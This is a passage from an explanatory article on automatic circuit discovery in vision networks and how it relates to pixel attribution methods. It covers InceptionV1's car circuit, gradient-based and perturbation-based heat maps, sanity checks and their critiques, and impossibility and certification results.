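# Automatic discovery of visual circuits and its relation to pixel attribution

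## Vision networks, heat maps and circuits

A visual circuit is a subset of the units or connections inside an image-recognition network that researchers propose is responsible for one behaviour, such as recognising a car. Automatic circuit discovery uses algorithms to search for such subsets. Pixel attribution methods score each pixel or region of an image by its importance to the network's output, and a heat map shows those scores over the image. Many circuit-discovery algorithms score the inside of a network with formulas close to those that pixel attribution applies to the image. Both belong to interpretability research, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and work on circuits is usually called mechanistic interpretability.

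### From an image to class scores

An image enters a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A convolutional network passes this grid through a series of layers. Each layer consists of channels, and each channel slides a small filter over the output of the layer before. At every position the channel multiplies the numbers inside the filter's window by a set of weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero, a step that goes by the name of ReLU. Channel $n$ therefore computes, at position $(x,y)$,

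$$a_n(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_n+\sum_{m}\sum_{i,j}W_{n,m}(i,j)\,a_m(x+i,\,y+j)\Big),$$

where $a_m$ is the output of channel $m$ in the previous layer, $W_{n,m}(i,j)$ is the weight for that channel at offset $(i,j)$ inside the window, and $b_n$ is a constant. If a weight is positive, a high value of channel $m$ at that offset raises the output of channel $n$; if the weight is negative, it lowers it.

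The weights are fixed after training, but the outputs $a_n$, called activations, depend on the image. A unit is any internal component whose output a researcher can read or alter. In a convolutional network the usual unit is the channel, which many papers call a neuron. Its activation is a map with one value for each position.

Values in later layers depend on larger parts of the image, and their channels tend to respond to more complex things, such as wheels or dog heads rather than edges and curves. Most of the early work on circuits used InceptionV1, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet challenge. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and its standard version has about 1.3 million of them in 1,000 classes. InceptionV1's layers have names such as mixed3a, mixed4b and mixed4c, and mixed4b outputs 512 maps of 14 by 14 values. The network averages each of its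 final maps to a single number, then computes a weighted sum of those numbers for every class. This sum is the class's raw score, or logit. The softmax formula then converts the logits to probabilities.

A vision transformer arrives at logits by a different route. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, took the transformer, an architecture from language processing, and applied it to images with as few changes as they could. Their network cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N=HW/P^2$ patches: 196 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16. A linear map turns each patch into a vector, the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and an extra vector, the class token, goes at the front of the sequence. The sequence then passes through layers of two blocks each:

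$$z'_\ell=\mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1}))+z_{\ell-1},\qquad z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell))+z'_\ell .$$

LN is a rescaling step. MSA is the attention block, which contains several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head uses the vectors to compute how strongly every position draws on every other position, then mixes information between them accordingly. The MLP block is a small network applied to each position separately, and its inner components are the MLP neurons. After the last layer, a linear classification head computes the logits from the class token's vector.

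Two features of this design affect the search for circuits. First, each block adds its output to its input, so the vector at any position is a running sum of contributions (the residual stream), and a researcher can remove one head's contribution while leaving the earlier ones untouched. Second, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, attention is global from the first layer, whereas a convolutional network has neighbourhood structure built into every layer. Information from one patch can therefore move anywhere in the sequence within a single layer. The smallest of their standard models, ViT-Base, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 MLP neurons, for a total of 144 heads and 36,864 MLP neurons.

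Nearly every method also uses the gradient. The gradient of a logit with respect to an activation or a pixel is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and the other values at the same stage stay fixed. If the gradient is 3, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. A single backward pass computes the gradients of one logit with respect to every pixel and activation, which takes much less computation than switching units off one at a time. But gradients describe only small changes, and removing a unit is a large change, so its effect can differ a good deal from what the gradient predicts.

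Some of the networks that circuit researchers study have no fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced one of these, CLIP, which matches images with text. CLIP has an image encoder, which may be a convolutional network or a vision transformer, and a text encoder that produces vectors of the same length. CLIP was trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity between the vectors of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. To classify a photograph, a user writes the names of the candidate classes, and the text encoder turns each name into a vector. The logit for each class is the similarity between its vector and the image's vector, times a constant. In this way CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy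 of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP, also appears often in circuit research.

### One photograph, two explanations

Suppose InceptionV1 gives "sports car" its highest logit for a photograph of a sports car on a street. A pixel attribution method scores each pixel with respect to that logit. The resulting heat map might be bright over the wheels and windows and dark over the road, which would locate the evidence in the picture but give no information about the layers in between. A circuit for the same behaviour is a list of internal parts: some channels that respond to wheels, others that respond to windows, a later channel that combines them, and perhaps the connections among them. This list shows which parts used the evidence, but not where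 the evidence is in the photograph. A heat map applies to one image and one output, whereas a circuit usually describes many images, since researchers look for the parts that matter across a whole set of car pictures.

Leaving the layers between pixels and output out of a heat map matters most when a unit responds to several unrelated things. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) calls such units polysemantic and argues, based on images of what excites this one, that no subtle common feature links the three. A heat map that is bright over the front of a car could look the same whether the evidence passed through this unit or through one that responds only to cars.

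Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) write in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* that most attribution methods either trace internal features back to the input or determine which features drive the output. Their own method instead assigns scores between one internal layer and the next.

### The car circuit in InceptionV1

Researchers found the first visual circuits by hand. Olah and colleagues defined a feature as a single unit or a weighted combination of units in one layer, and a circuit as a subgraph of the network made up of features and the weighted connections between them. The circuits they worked with often had fewer than a dozen features. They first established what the individual units respond to, then read the weights between them.

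The first stage relied on feature visualisation and dataset examples. Feature visualisation starts from an arbitrary image and follows the gradient, adjusting the image step by step to make the chosen unit's activation as high as possible. Dataset examples are the real photographs that activate the unit most. Each method makes up for a weakness of the other. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk by Olah, illustrates this with unit 409 of layer mixed4b, whose top photographs all contain dog heads. The photographs alone don't show whether the unit responds to heads, to snouts, or to a kind of fur found only on heads. The visualisation shows snout, eyes and fur in one overall arrangement, which suggests that the unit responds to heads.

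The car circuit centres on unit 447 in layer mixed4c, which responds to cars. Of the 512 channels in the layer below, mixed4b, channels 237, 373 and 491 have the largest weights into this unit. According to the visualisations, they respond to wheels, windows and car bodies. Each pair of channels is connected by a small grid of weights, one for each offset in the window. Wheels excite the car unit at the bottom of its window, and windows excite it at the top. Together, the weights describe a rough procedure for recognising a car.

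Many connections in InceptionV1 pass through an intermediate step that reduces the number of channels before the larger filter applies. Olah and colleagues simplified their reading by multiplying the two sets of weights together, which ignores the ReLU between them. They also presented their general claims about features and circuits as speculative. They consider a claim about a circuit testable because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. In his talk, Olah reported such an edit to another circuit. When the team removed a unit for dog heads and necks facing right, the network misclassified animals that faced right. *Zoom In* bases its case for the car circuit on the weights and the visualisations.

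The same circuit was an early sign that tracing circuits by hand would become hard. In the layer after mixed4c, the network spreads the car feature over several units that respond mainly to dogs, and has no dedicated car unit. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They suggest that it saves units and does little harm as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same picture.

### Why hand work did not scale

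InceptionV1 is a small network by later standards, with around 10,000 units, and Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, invited researchers to work through it together, unit by unit. Olah and colleagues describe spending thousands of hours on individual neurons. In his 2020 talk, Olah said the team understood about 3,000 units "quite well", with roughly 80% coverage in the early layers, where features are simplest. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the same series, restricts part of its analysis to one unit because some of the experiments needed so much manual labour.

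Tracing circuits by hand was laborious, and it had other difficulties. Polysemantic units multiply the connections to consider. Olah and colleagues point out that when a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. In transformers, an attention head computes how strongly one patch draws on another separately for each image, so there is no fixed grid of weights between patches to inspect. The procedure also depends on a person recognising what a visualisation depicts. Olah listed extending this work to very large models as an open question. Researchers developed algorithms to automate the search in language models and in vision networks, and the one by Rajaram and colleagues recovered all four units of the car circuit.

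### What an automatic method has to specify

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual procedure, which is to define a concept through a dataset, represent the model as a graph, and extract a small subgraph whose components are necessary or sufficient for the behaviour. In practice, the designers of a method make four choices.

- The concept dataset is the set of example images that tells the algorithm which behaviour to look for. For the car circuit, Rajaram and colleagues used 100 photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. The choice has consequences, since a circuit found from crocodiles on land, to take an example from Anani and colleagues, may do badly on crocodiles in water.
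- The set of components determines what a circuit can consist of. A node-based circuit is a selection of units, such as channels, MLP neurons or attention heads. An edge-based circuit is a selection of connections, so it can include one of a unit's connections and leave out another, which helps when the unit is polysemantic.
- The scoring rule ranks the components. It may multiply a unit's activation by a gradient, or it may remove a connection and record how far a logit moves. Every rule also needs a cut-off, such as a fixed number of units per layer or a largest acceptable loss.
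- The test checks the selected circuit by intervening in the network. Rajaram and colleagues, for instance, set the circuit's units to zero and measured how far the accuracy fell.

Ablation tests a unit or connection by removing its contribution, for example by setting it to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation from one input with the activation from another and measures the effect on the output. Often one input, called clean, contains the evidence of interest, and the other, called corrupted, lacks it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs of an object as clean inputs. Its corrupted inputs are the same photographs after software has replaced the object with plausible background.

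A circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the network still produces the behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. It is necessary if ablating the circuit removes the behaviour. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when a network has two separate routes for recognising a car and either one works alone.

A circuit is faithful if, run alone, it gives the same outputs as the full model, including the model's errors. Papers often measure something weaker under this name, and how to measure it is a matter of dispute. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit $E_C$ faithful when

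$$\mathcal{M}_T(E)-\mathcal{M}_T(E_C)\le\epsilon,$$

where $E$ is the full set of connections, $\mathcal{M}_T$ is performance on the task, such as accuracy, and $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. Equal accuracy does not guarantee equal answers: a model and a circuit that are each right on 80 of 100 images may disagree on as many as 40 of them.

Researchers commonly compare two circuits by their overlap, also called the Jaccard index or IoU, which is the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. Two circuits of ten units each, with five in common, have an overlap of 5/15, or about 0.33.

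## How pixel attribution assigns importance, and how far it can be trusted

The simplest pixel attribution method is the gradient itself. Let $x$ be an image, written as a list of pixel values $x_1,\dots,x_d$, and let $S(x)$ be the logit of the class in question. The gradient method gives value $i$ the score

$$E_{\mathrm{grad}}(x)_i=\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Programs usually combine the scores of a pixel's three colour values into one before they draw the heat map.

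If the network were a weighted sum, $S(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, the gradient at pixel $i$ would be $w_i$ for every image. It would measure how sensitive the model is to the pixel, but would not reflect how bright the pixel is in a particular image. Multiplying the gradient by the input includes the brightness, giving the score $x_i\,\partial S/\partial x_i = w_ix_i$, which is the amount the pixel adds to the sum.

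ReLUs make real networks nonlinear, and the gradients can differ sharply between neighbouring pixels, so the heat maps look grainy. Two popular variants produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass. Its maps show crisp outlines, but they no longer measure how fast the logit changes with each pixel.

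### Saturation, completeness and the baseline

A gradient is also uninformative where a function has levelled off. Take a model with one input,

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 from there on. One can think of $x$ as the amount of wheel visible in a photograph: beyond a certain amount, more wheel makes no difference. At $x=2$ the output is 1, and it is 1 only because of the input, yet the gradient there is 0. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, mention gradient times input as a possible answer to saturation, but in this case it gives $2\times 0=0$ as well.

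Integrated gradients deal with the problem by collecting gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline image $\bar x$, which stands for the absence of evidence and is often all black, and the method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$E_{\mathrm{IG}}(x)_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In the example, $x=2$ and $\bar x=0$, so the path consists of the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path, where $2\alpha<1$, and 0 for the second half. The integral is therefore $\tfrac12$, and the score is $2\times\tfrac12=1$.

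This equals $f(2)-f(0)$, and the agreement is no accident. By the chain rule, the rate at which $S$ changes along the path is the sum over all pixels of $(x_i-\bar x_i)$ times the gradient at that point. Integrating this rate from the baseline to the image gives the total change, so the scores of all pixels add up to $S(x)-S(\bar x)$. This property is completeness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, state it for a whole distribution $\mu$ of baselines. A method $\Phi$ is complete if, for every model, image and choice of $\mu$,

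$$\sum_{i}\Phi(S,\mu,x)_i=S(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,S(X).$$

A single black image is the case in which $\mu$ puts all its weight on one point. For a linear model, integrated gradients reduce to $(x_i-\bar x_i)\,w_i$. (Adebayo and colleagues print this result with an extra factor of one half, which would break completeness.)

Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so a method that assigned the entire difference to the top-left pixel would satisfy it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that split an output into a sum of scores, lists agreement with the total among the measures in use and notes that complete methods pass it trivially.

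The scores also depend on the baseline. In the example, the same function and input give a score of 1 with a baseline of 0, 0.5 with a baseline of 0.5, and 0 with a baseline of 1.5. With a black baseline, the factor $x_i-\bar x_i$ is zero for every black pixel in a photograph, so a black tyre gets a score of zero however much the network relies on it. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels. Bilodeau and colleagues compared two baselines for integrated gradients, all zeros and the minimum of each feature, and all zeros generally did worse. They add that, without strong knowledge of the data and the model, a user cannot tell in advance which baseline suits the task.

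### Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation

Grad-CAM stops the backward pass early. Instead of going down to the pixels, it takes the gradient of the logit with respect to the maps $A^k$ that the channels of the last convolutional layer output. It averages each channel's gradient over the $Z$ positions of the map, uses the average as a weight for the channel, and adds up the weighted maps:

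$$\alpha_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad E_{\text{Grad-CAM}}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Big).$$

The ReLU discards positions that count against the class. The result is a coarse grid, which is then stretched to the size of the photograph.

In InceptionV1, the logit is a weighted sum of the averages of the final maps plus a constant, $S=b+\sum_k w_k\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}A^k_{ij}$. The gradient with respect to any single value of map $k$ is $w_k/Z$, so $\alpha_k=w_k/Z$. Before the final ReLU, Grad-CAM therefore divides the logit, minus the constant $b$, exactly among positions in the last layer. In networks with more layers after the last convolution, the weights are only a local approximation. Either way, a value's position in the grid only roughly indicates which pixels influenced it, because each value depends on a large part of the image.

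Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes all the way back to the pixels, but passes shares of the output backwards instead of gradients. It starts with the logit as the relevance of the output. Each unit $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its input:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{a_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}a_{i'}w_{i'j}}\,R_j .$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $i$ to $j$. Suppose a unit has relevance 6 and receives contributions of 4, 3 and −1. The contributions add up to 6, so the three sources get relevance 4, 3 and −1. The relevance in each layer adds up to the relevance in the layer above, apart from what the constants in the network absorb.

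With this basic rule, LRP coincides with gradient times input at the pixels if the network has only ReLU units and no constants, and the relevance of each unit $j$ in a higher layer equals its activation times its gradient, $R_j=a_jg_j$. For an active unit the denominator is $a_j$, which cancels, leaving $R_i=a_i\sum_jw_{ij}g_j$, where the sum is over the active units and equals the gradient at unit $i$. The relation therefore carries over from layer to layer down to the pixels. Adebayo and colleagues cite the same equivalence for a version of LRP with a small stabilising constant in the denominator, and for DeepLIFT, a related method.

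In practice, LRP users vary the rule from layer to layer, and these variants do differ from gradient times input. One of them, the γ-rule, multiplies the positive weights by $1+\gamma$ before dividing. With $\gamma=1$, the contributions above become 8, 6 and −1, and the relevance of 6 is split into shares of about 3.7, 2.8 and −0.5. The total stays the same, but positive evidence dominates and the maps become less noisy. LRP also assigns a relevance score to every unit it passes through, and a later extension, concept relevance propagation, uses these scores to follow one internal concept at a time.

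### Masks and Shapley values

Other methods need no access to the inside of the network. Occlusion slides a grey or black square across the image and records how far the class score falls at each place. RISE uses many random masks instead. If $m_k$ is a mask with values near 1 where the image stays visible and near 0 where it does not, and $p$ is the average visible share, then

$$E_{\mathrm{RISE}}(x)_i\approx\frac{1}{Np}\sum_{k=1}^{N}S(x\odot m_k)\,m_k(i),$$

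where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel scores highly if the network tends to give a high class score when that pixel is visible. LIME, a third method, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image and reads the scores from its weights.

Occlusion works poorly when evidence is redundant. A classifier might output 1 for "car" if an image contains a wheel or a window, and 0 if it contains neither. When an image contains both, covering either one alone leaves the output at 1, so occlusion gives both parts a score of 0.

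Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this by asking what a part adds to every possible selection of the others. If $v(T)$ is the output when only the parts in the set $T$ come from the real image and a baseline supplies the rest, the score of part $i$ among $n$ parts is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{T\not\ni i}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T)\big].$$

Adding the wheel to the empty set raises the output by 1, and adding it to the window raises the output by 0. Each change has weight $\tfrac12$, so the wheel's score is $\tfrac12$. The same calculation gives the window $\tfrac12$, and the two scores add up to 1, the full change in output. Shapley values are complete for any function, but computing them exactly requires a sum over every subset. The 196 patches of a small vision transformer have $2^{196}$ subsets, or about $10^{59}$, so SHAP, the best-known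 implementation, approximates the values. For images, its software blocks out groups of pixels.

### Randomising the network

These methods often disagree about the same photograph, and nobody knows the correct heat map for a trained network. Early evaluations relied heavily on whether a map looked sensible. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that this was unsafe by comparing the maps of several methods with the output of an edge detector, a classical image filter that uses no network. Some of the pairs looked very similar.

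They then proposed two checks. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and computes the heat map again. If the map stays the same, it can't depend on anything the network learned. The cascading version of this check randomises the weights layer by layer, starting at the output, which took 17 steps for Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1. The second check shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the false labels. A method that produces the same map for this network and for one trained on true labels can't explain how images relate to labels.

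Gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and a combination of it with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on the measure. The outline of a bird stayed visible through many steps of randomisation, and the ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when the team ignored the signs of the scores. When the signs were included, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The outline stayed visible because both methods multiply the image by another factor, and the image shows through even when that factor is noise.

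The checks became a standard tool, but their design drew criticism. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images confounds the result. Each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains only a digit. Random and trained networks may well both respond to it, in which case similar maps are no basis for judging the attribution method. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the right answer is known. In one, images contained both a digit and an added shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. In another, a network saw pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, and had to label only the object from one group of classes. On these tasks guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, gave visibly different maps for random networks, and did as well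 as the plain gradient. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they argue that the check, done with care, may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports a more damaging problem, that the randomisation check can rank methods differently from another test. In that other test, the researchers covered the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred patches. Guided backpropagation ranked poorly on the randomisation check, but on the covering test it and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The researchers attribute the difference to two causes.

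One is noise. Researchers often compare the maps before and after randomisation with SSIM, an index of structural similarity, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure random noise have zero covariance, so the factor is close to zero and the method that produced them passes with top marks. Grainy gradient maps profit from the same effect.

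The other cause is that a network with random upper layers still shares much with the original. The lower layers are intact, and if they don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove that if every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as those in another, the group with smaller activations seldom contributes more when the weights are random. For two groups of equal size and $K=10$, their formula gives a probability of about 3% that it does. In ResNet-34, a network with skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, randomising a layer left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their old values. A faithful heat map of such a network ought to stay similar, and the check would penalise it for that.

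Binder and colleagues conclude that the check can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. More recent work partly reflects this conclusion. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which proposes a new family of attribution methods, randomises the last three layers of a VGG16 network and treats the result as a complementary diagnostic, citing the check's known shortcomings. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, describes a refinement that averages the comparison over noisy copies of each image. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers and adds a second check that shuffles the image's pixels. It scores the first check as one minus the absolute correlation between the maps, so a method that returned random noise would again score very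 well.

### Deleting and inserting pixels

The covering test that Binder and colleagues used belongs to the most common group of evaluations. Its logic is that removing the pixels with the highest scores should destroy the prediction quickly. A deletion test sets pixels to zero in the order of their scores and plots the probability of the original class against the share of pixels removed. An insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in the same order. If $x^{(q)}$ is the image after deletion or insertion of the top fraction $q$ of pixels, and $s$ is the class score, the result is the area under the curve,

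$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_0^1 s\big(x^{(q)}\big)\,dq .$$

A small area under the probability curve is good for deletion, and a large area is good for insertion. Suppose that, for one heat map, the class probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0 as a program deletes successive quarters of the image. The area is about 0.23. A second heat map, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, does worse because its area is about 0.54.

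*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) interprets insertion as a causal test, in which restoring the features that the heat map picks out should reproduce the model's original response. But the partly restored images have thousands of black holes and resemble nothing in the training data. If the class probability drops, the cause may be the loss of the car's wheels or the holes themselves. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, regards this as the basic weakness of the whole approach. It also finds that deletion, insertion, ROAR and ROAD rank methods differently. ROAR retrains the network on images with pixels removed so that it is used to the holes, but the test then concerns a different network from the one the heat map was meant to explain. ROAD fills the gaps with values estimated from the surrounding pixels.

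*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows experimentally and theoretically that the ranking of attribution methods under deletion and insertion changes with what replaces the missing pixels. Fillings that remove the information produce unnatural images, and inpainting, which fills the gaps with plausible content, does not resolve the conflict between removing information and keeping the image natural. The deletion and insertion tests therefore share the baseline problem of integrated gradients, one of the methods they are used to judge. If a method and its test use the same black baseline, they may agree for that reason alone. *Learn to Rank* (2026), a paper on training a network to produce heat maps, reports its deletion and insertion results as averages over black, mean-coloured and blurred fillings. Averaging makes a ranking less dependent on any single filling, but the results still come from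 altered images.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examines cases in which the network makes the same prediction for a masked image as for the original, but through different computations in its layers. A heat map can then score well even though the pixels it marks are not the ones that led to the original prediction. To detect this, the paper proposes comparing the activations for the masked and clean images layer by layer, and testing whether an entirely black input produces evidence for the class.

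### What complete and linear scores cannot guarantee

Better tests would help to choose among methods, but Bilodeau and colleagues (preprint 2022, *PNAS* 2024) asked whether scores of a certain kind can tell a user anything about how the output responds to small changes in the input. For example, if a pixel, or the watermark on an X-ray, were slightly different, would the output change, and in which direction?

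The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Linear here means if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The saturation example shows how such a method can fail. At $x=2$, the function $f$ from that example is flat, $h(x)=x/2$ is rising, and $k(x)$, which equals $2x$ up to $x=1$ and $3-x$ afterwards, is falling. All three functions are 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at $x=2$. With a single input, completeness requires the score to equal the whole change in output, so every complete method gives all three the score 1. The score alone cannot show whether raising the input would increase the output, decrease it or leave it unchanged.

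Bilodeau and colleagues generalise this construction. They fix an image, a feature and a small interval around that feature's value, and let $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$ be any two ways the model might behave on the interval, such as rising and falling. They need two assumptions:

- The baseline must have some probability of lying outside the interval. A black image satisfies this for any pixel that isn't itself nearly black.
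- The set of possible models must be rich enough to contain functions that follow $g^{(0)}$ or $g^{(1)}$ on the interval and are piecewise linear with two pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions when the behaviours themselves are piecewise linear.

Under these assumptions a model with either behaviour can receive any score whatsoever. A user who decides between the two behaviours from the score alone has a certain specificity (the chance of accepting $g^{(0)}$ when it is true) and sensitivity (the chance of rejecting it when $g^{(1)}$ is true), both for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

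$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin flip already reaches equality. A positive score therefore doesn't guarantee that increasing a pixel's value would raise the logit, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that the network ignores the pixel. The plain gradient is not complete, and for sufficiently small changes it answers the question of whether the output is sensitive to the feature correctly every time.

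The guarantee concerns the worst case, so attribution might work better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for the family $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn at random from a normal distribution and suitable baselines, the score at $x=1$ has the wrong sign more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images (handwritten digits, small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs). They then compared the scores with what happened when they changed one feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing on almost every dataset. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better on some of the tabular data, but were also near chance on images.

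The image experiments tested how the output responds to a single pixel, using ten pixels per test image. They did not measure how well the methods rank regions such as a wheel, which are what people usually care about when they look at a heat map. The theorem does extend to groups of features, though. It is also consistent with completeness, which guarantees that the attributions divide up the difference in output between the image and the baseline, but it is a mistake to read that division as a prediction about small changes.

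The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the task precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether a network reacts to a watermark, one changes the watermark many times and watches the output. They work out how many queries this takes if the model is $L$-Lipschitz, meaning that its output never changes more than $L$ times as fast as its input. To detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ in the output when one feature varies by up to $\delta$, a test with $n$ queries never raises a false alarm and has sensitivity

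$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n .$$

For $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, five queries are enough for a sensitivity of 92%, but the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a ten-pixel watermark requires roughly 20,000 queries, and they describe finding efficient methods with guarantees as an open problem.

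*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit. When features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Completeness here is a property of the ranking, not of the sum of the scores. The proof starts from the fact that models can differ in how they use such features. Its worked cases are tree ensembles and the Lasso, a form of linear regression, so it is not direct evidence about vision networks. But neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so it is natural to ask whether the same limit applies to images.

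### Certified heat maps

Earlier work showed that imperceptible changes to a photograph can drastically alter its heat map without changing the prediction. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025) developed the first method that gives a guarantee for each pixel of the map's robustness to such changes.

They first reduce the heat map to two values, 1 for the top $K\%$ of pixels and 0 for the rest. Then they add random Gaussian noise to the photograph, compute the reduced map again, and repeat this 100 times. A pixel that falls in the top group with probability above a threshold $\tau$ gets the certified label 1, one that falls in the bottom group that often gets 0, and for all other pixels the method abstains. A theorem from randomised smoothing, a general technique for proving robustness, then guarantees that the certified labels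 stay the same for every alteration of the photograph with a Euclidean length below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since the probabilities are estimates from samples, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The main experiments used $\sigma=0.15$ and $\tau=0.75$, which gives $R\approx0.10$.

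That radius is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows a change of about 25 grey levels out of 255 in a single colour value, or less than a tenth of a grey level in every value of a 224 by 224 photograph at once. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed, two-valued map, not the original.

Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks, including ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, using 100 photographs that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified confidently. With pixel-level scores, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by LRP. The share was close to zero for the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. All methods were more stable when scores were computed at the last layer and stretched to full image size.

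An attribution method can be stable without being correct. One that marked the same corner of every photograph would have every pixel certified. To check whether the certified pixels lie in the right place, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a grid and measured how many of the pixels certified as important fell within the photograph of the target class. They also deleted the certified pixels step by step. LRP and RISE had the best balance of stability, localisation and deletion results. RISE also had the best balance on the vision transformer, where the team did not test LRP because it was difficult to adapt.

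The three measures conflicted most clearly for the gradient and guided backpropagation at the last layer of ResNet-18. Both methods produced nearly the same grid-like pattern whatever the noise, so they had very high certification rates, but they located the right photograph no better than chance. Deleting the pixels they marked still made the network's confidence collapse. Anani and colleagues suggest that the grid of deleted pixels itself disrupted the prediction, even though it did not cover the relevant part of the image.

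## Tracing circuits by attribution between layers

Cross-Layer Attribution (CLA) scores connections between pairs of units in neighbouring layers using a formula similar to gradient times input, then searches the scores for a group of strongly connected units. Rajaram and colleagues presented the method at a workshop of the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023 and released the paper as a preprint in 2024.

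"Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits" defines a circuit as a subgraph that uses input features to build an intermediate representation that later affects the output. Unlike some work on language models, the paper does not require a circuit to account for most of the output. Its method can therefore look for concepts that have no logit of their own, which is useful in networks such as CLIP.

### Scoring a pair of units

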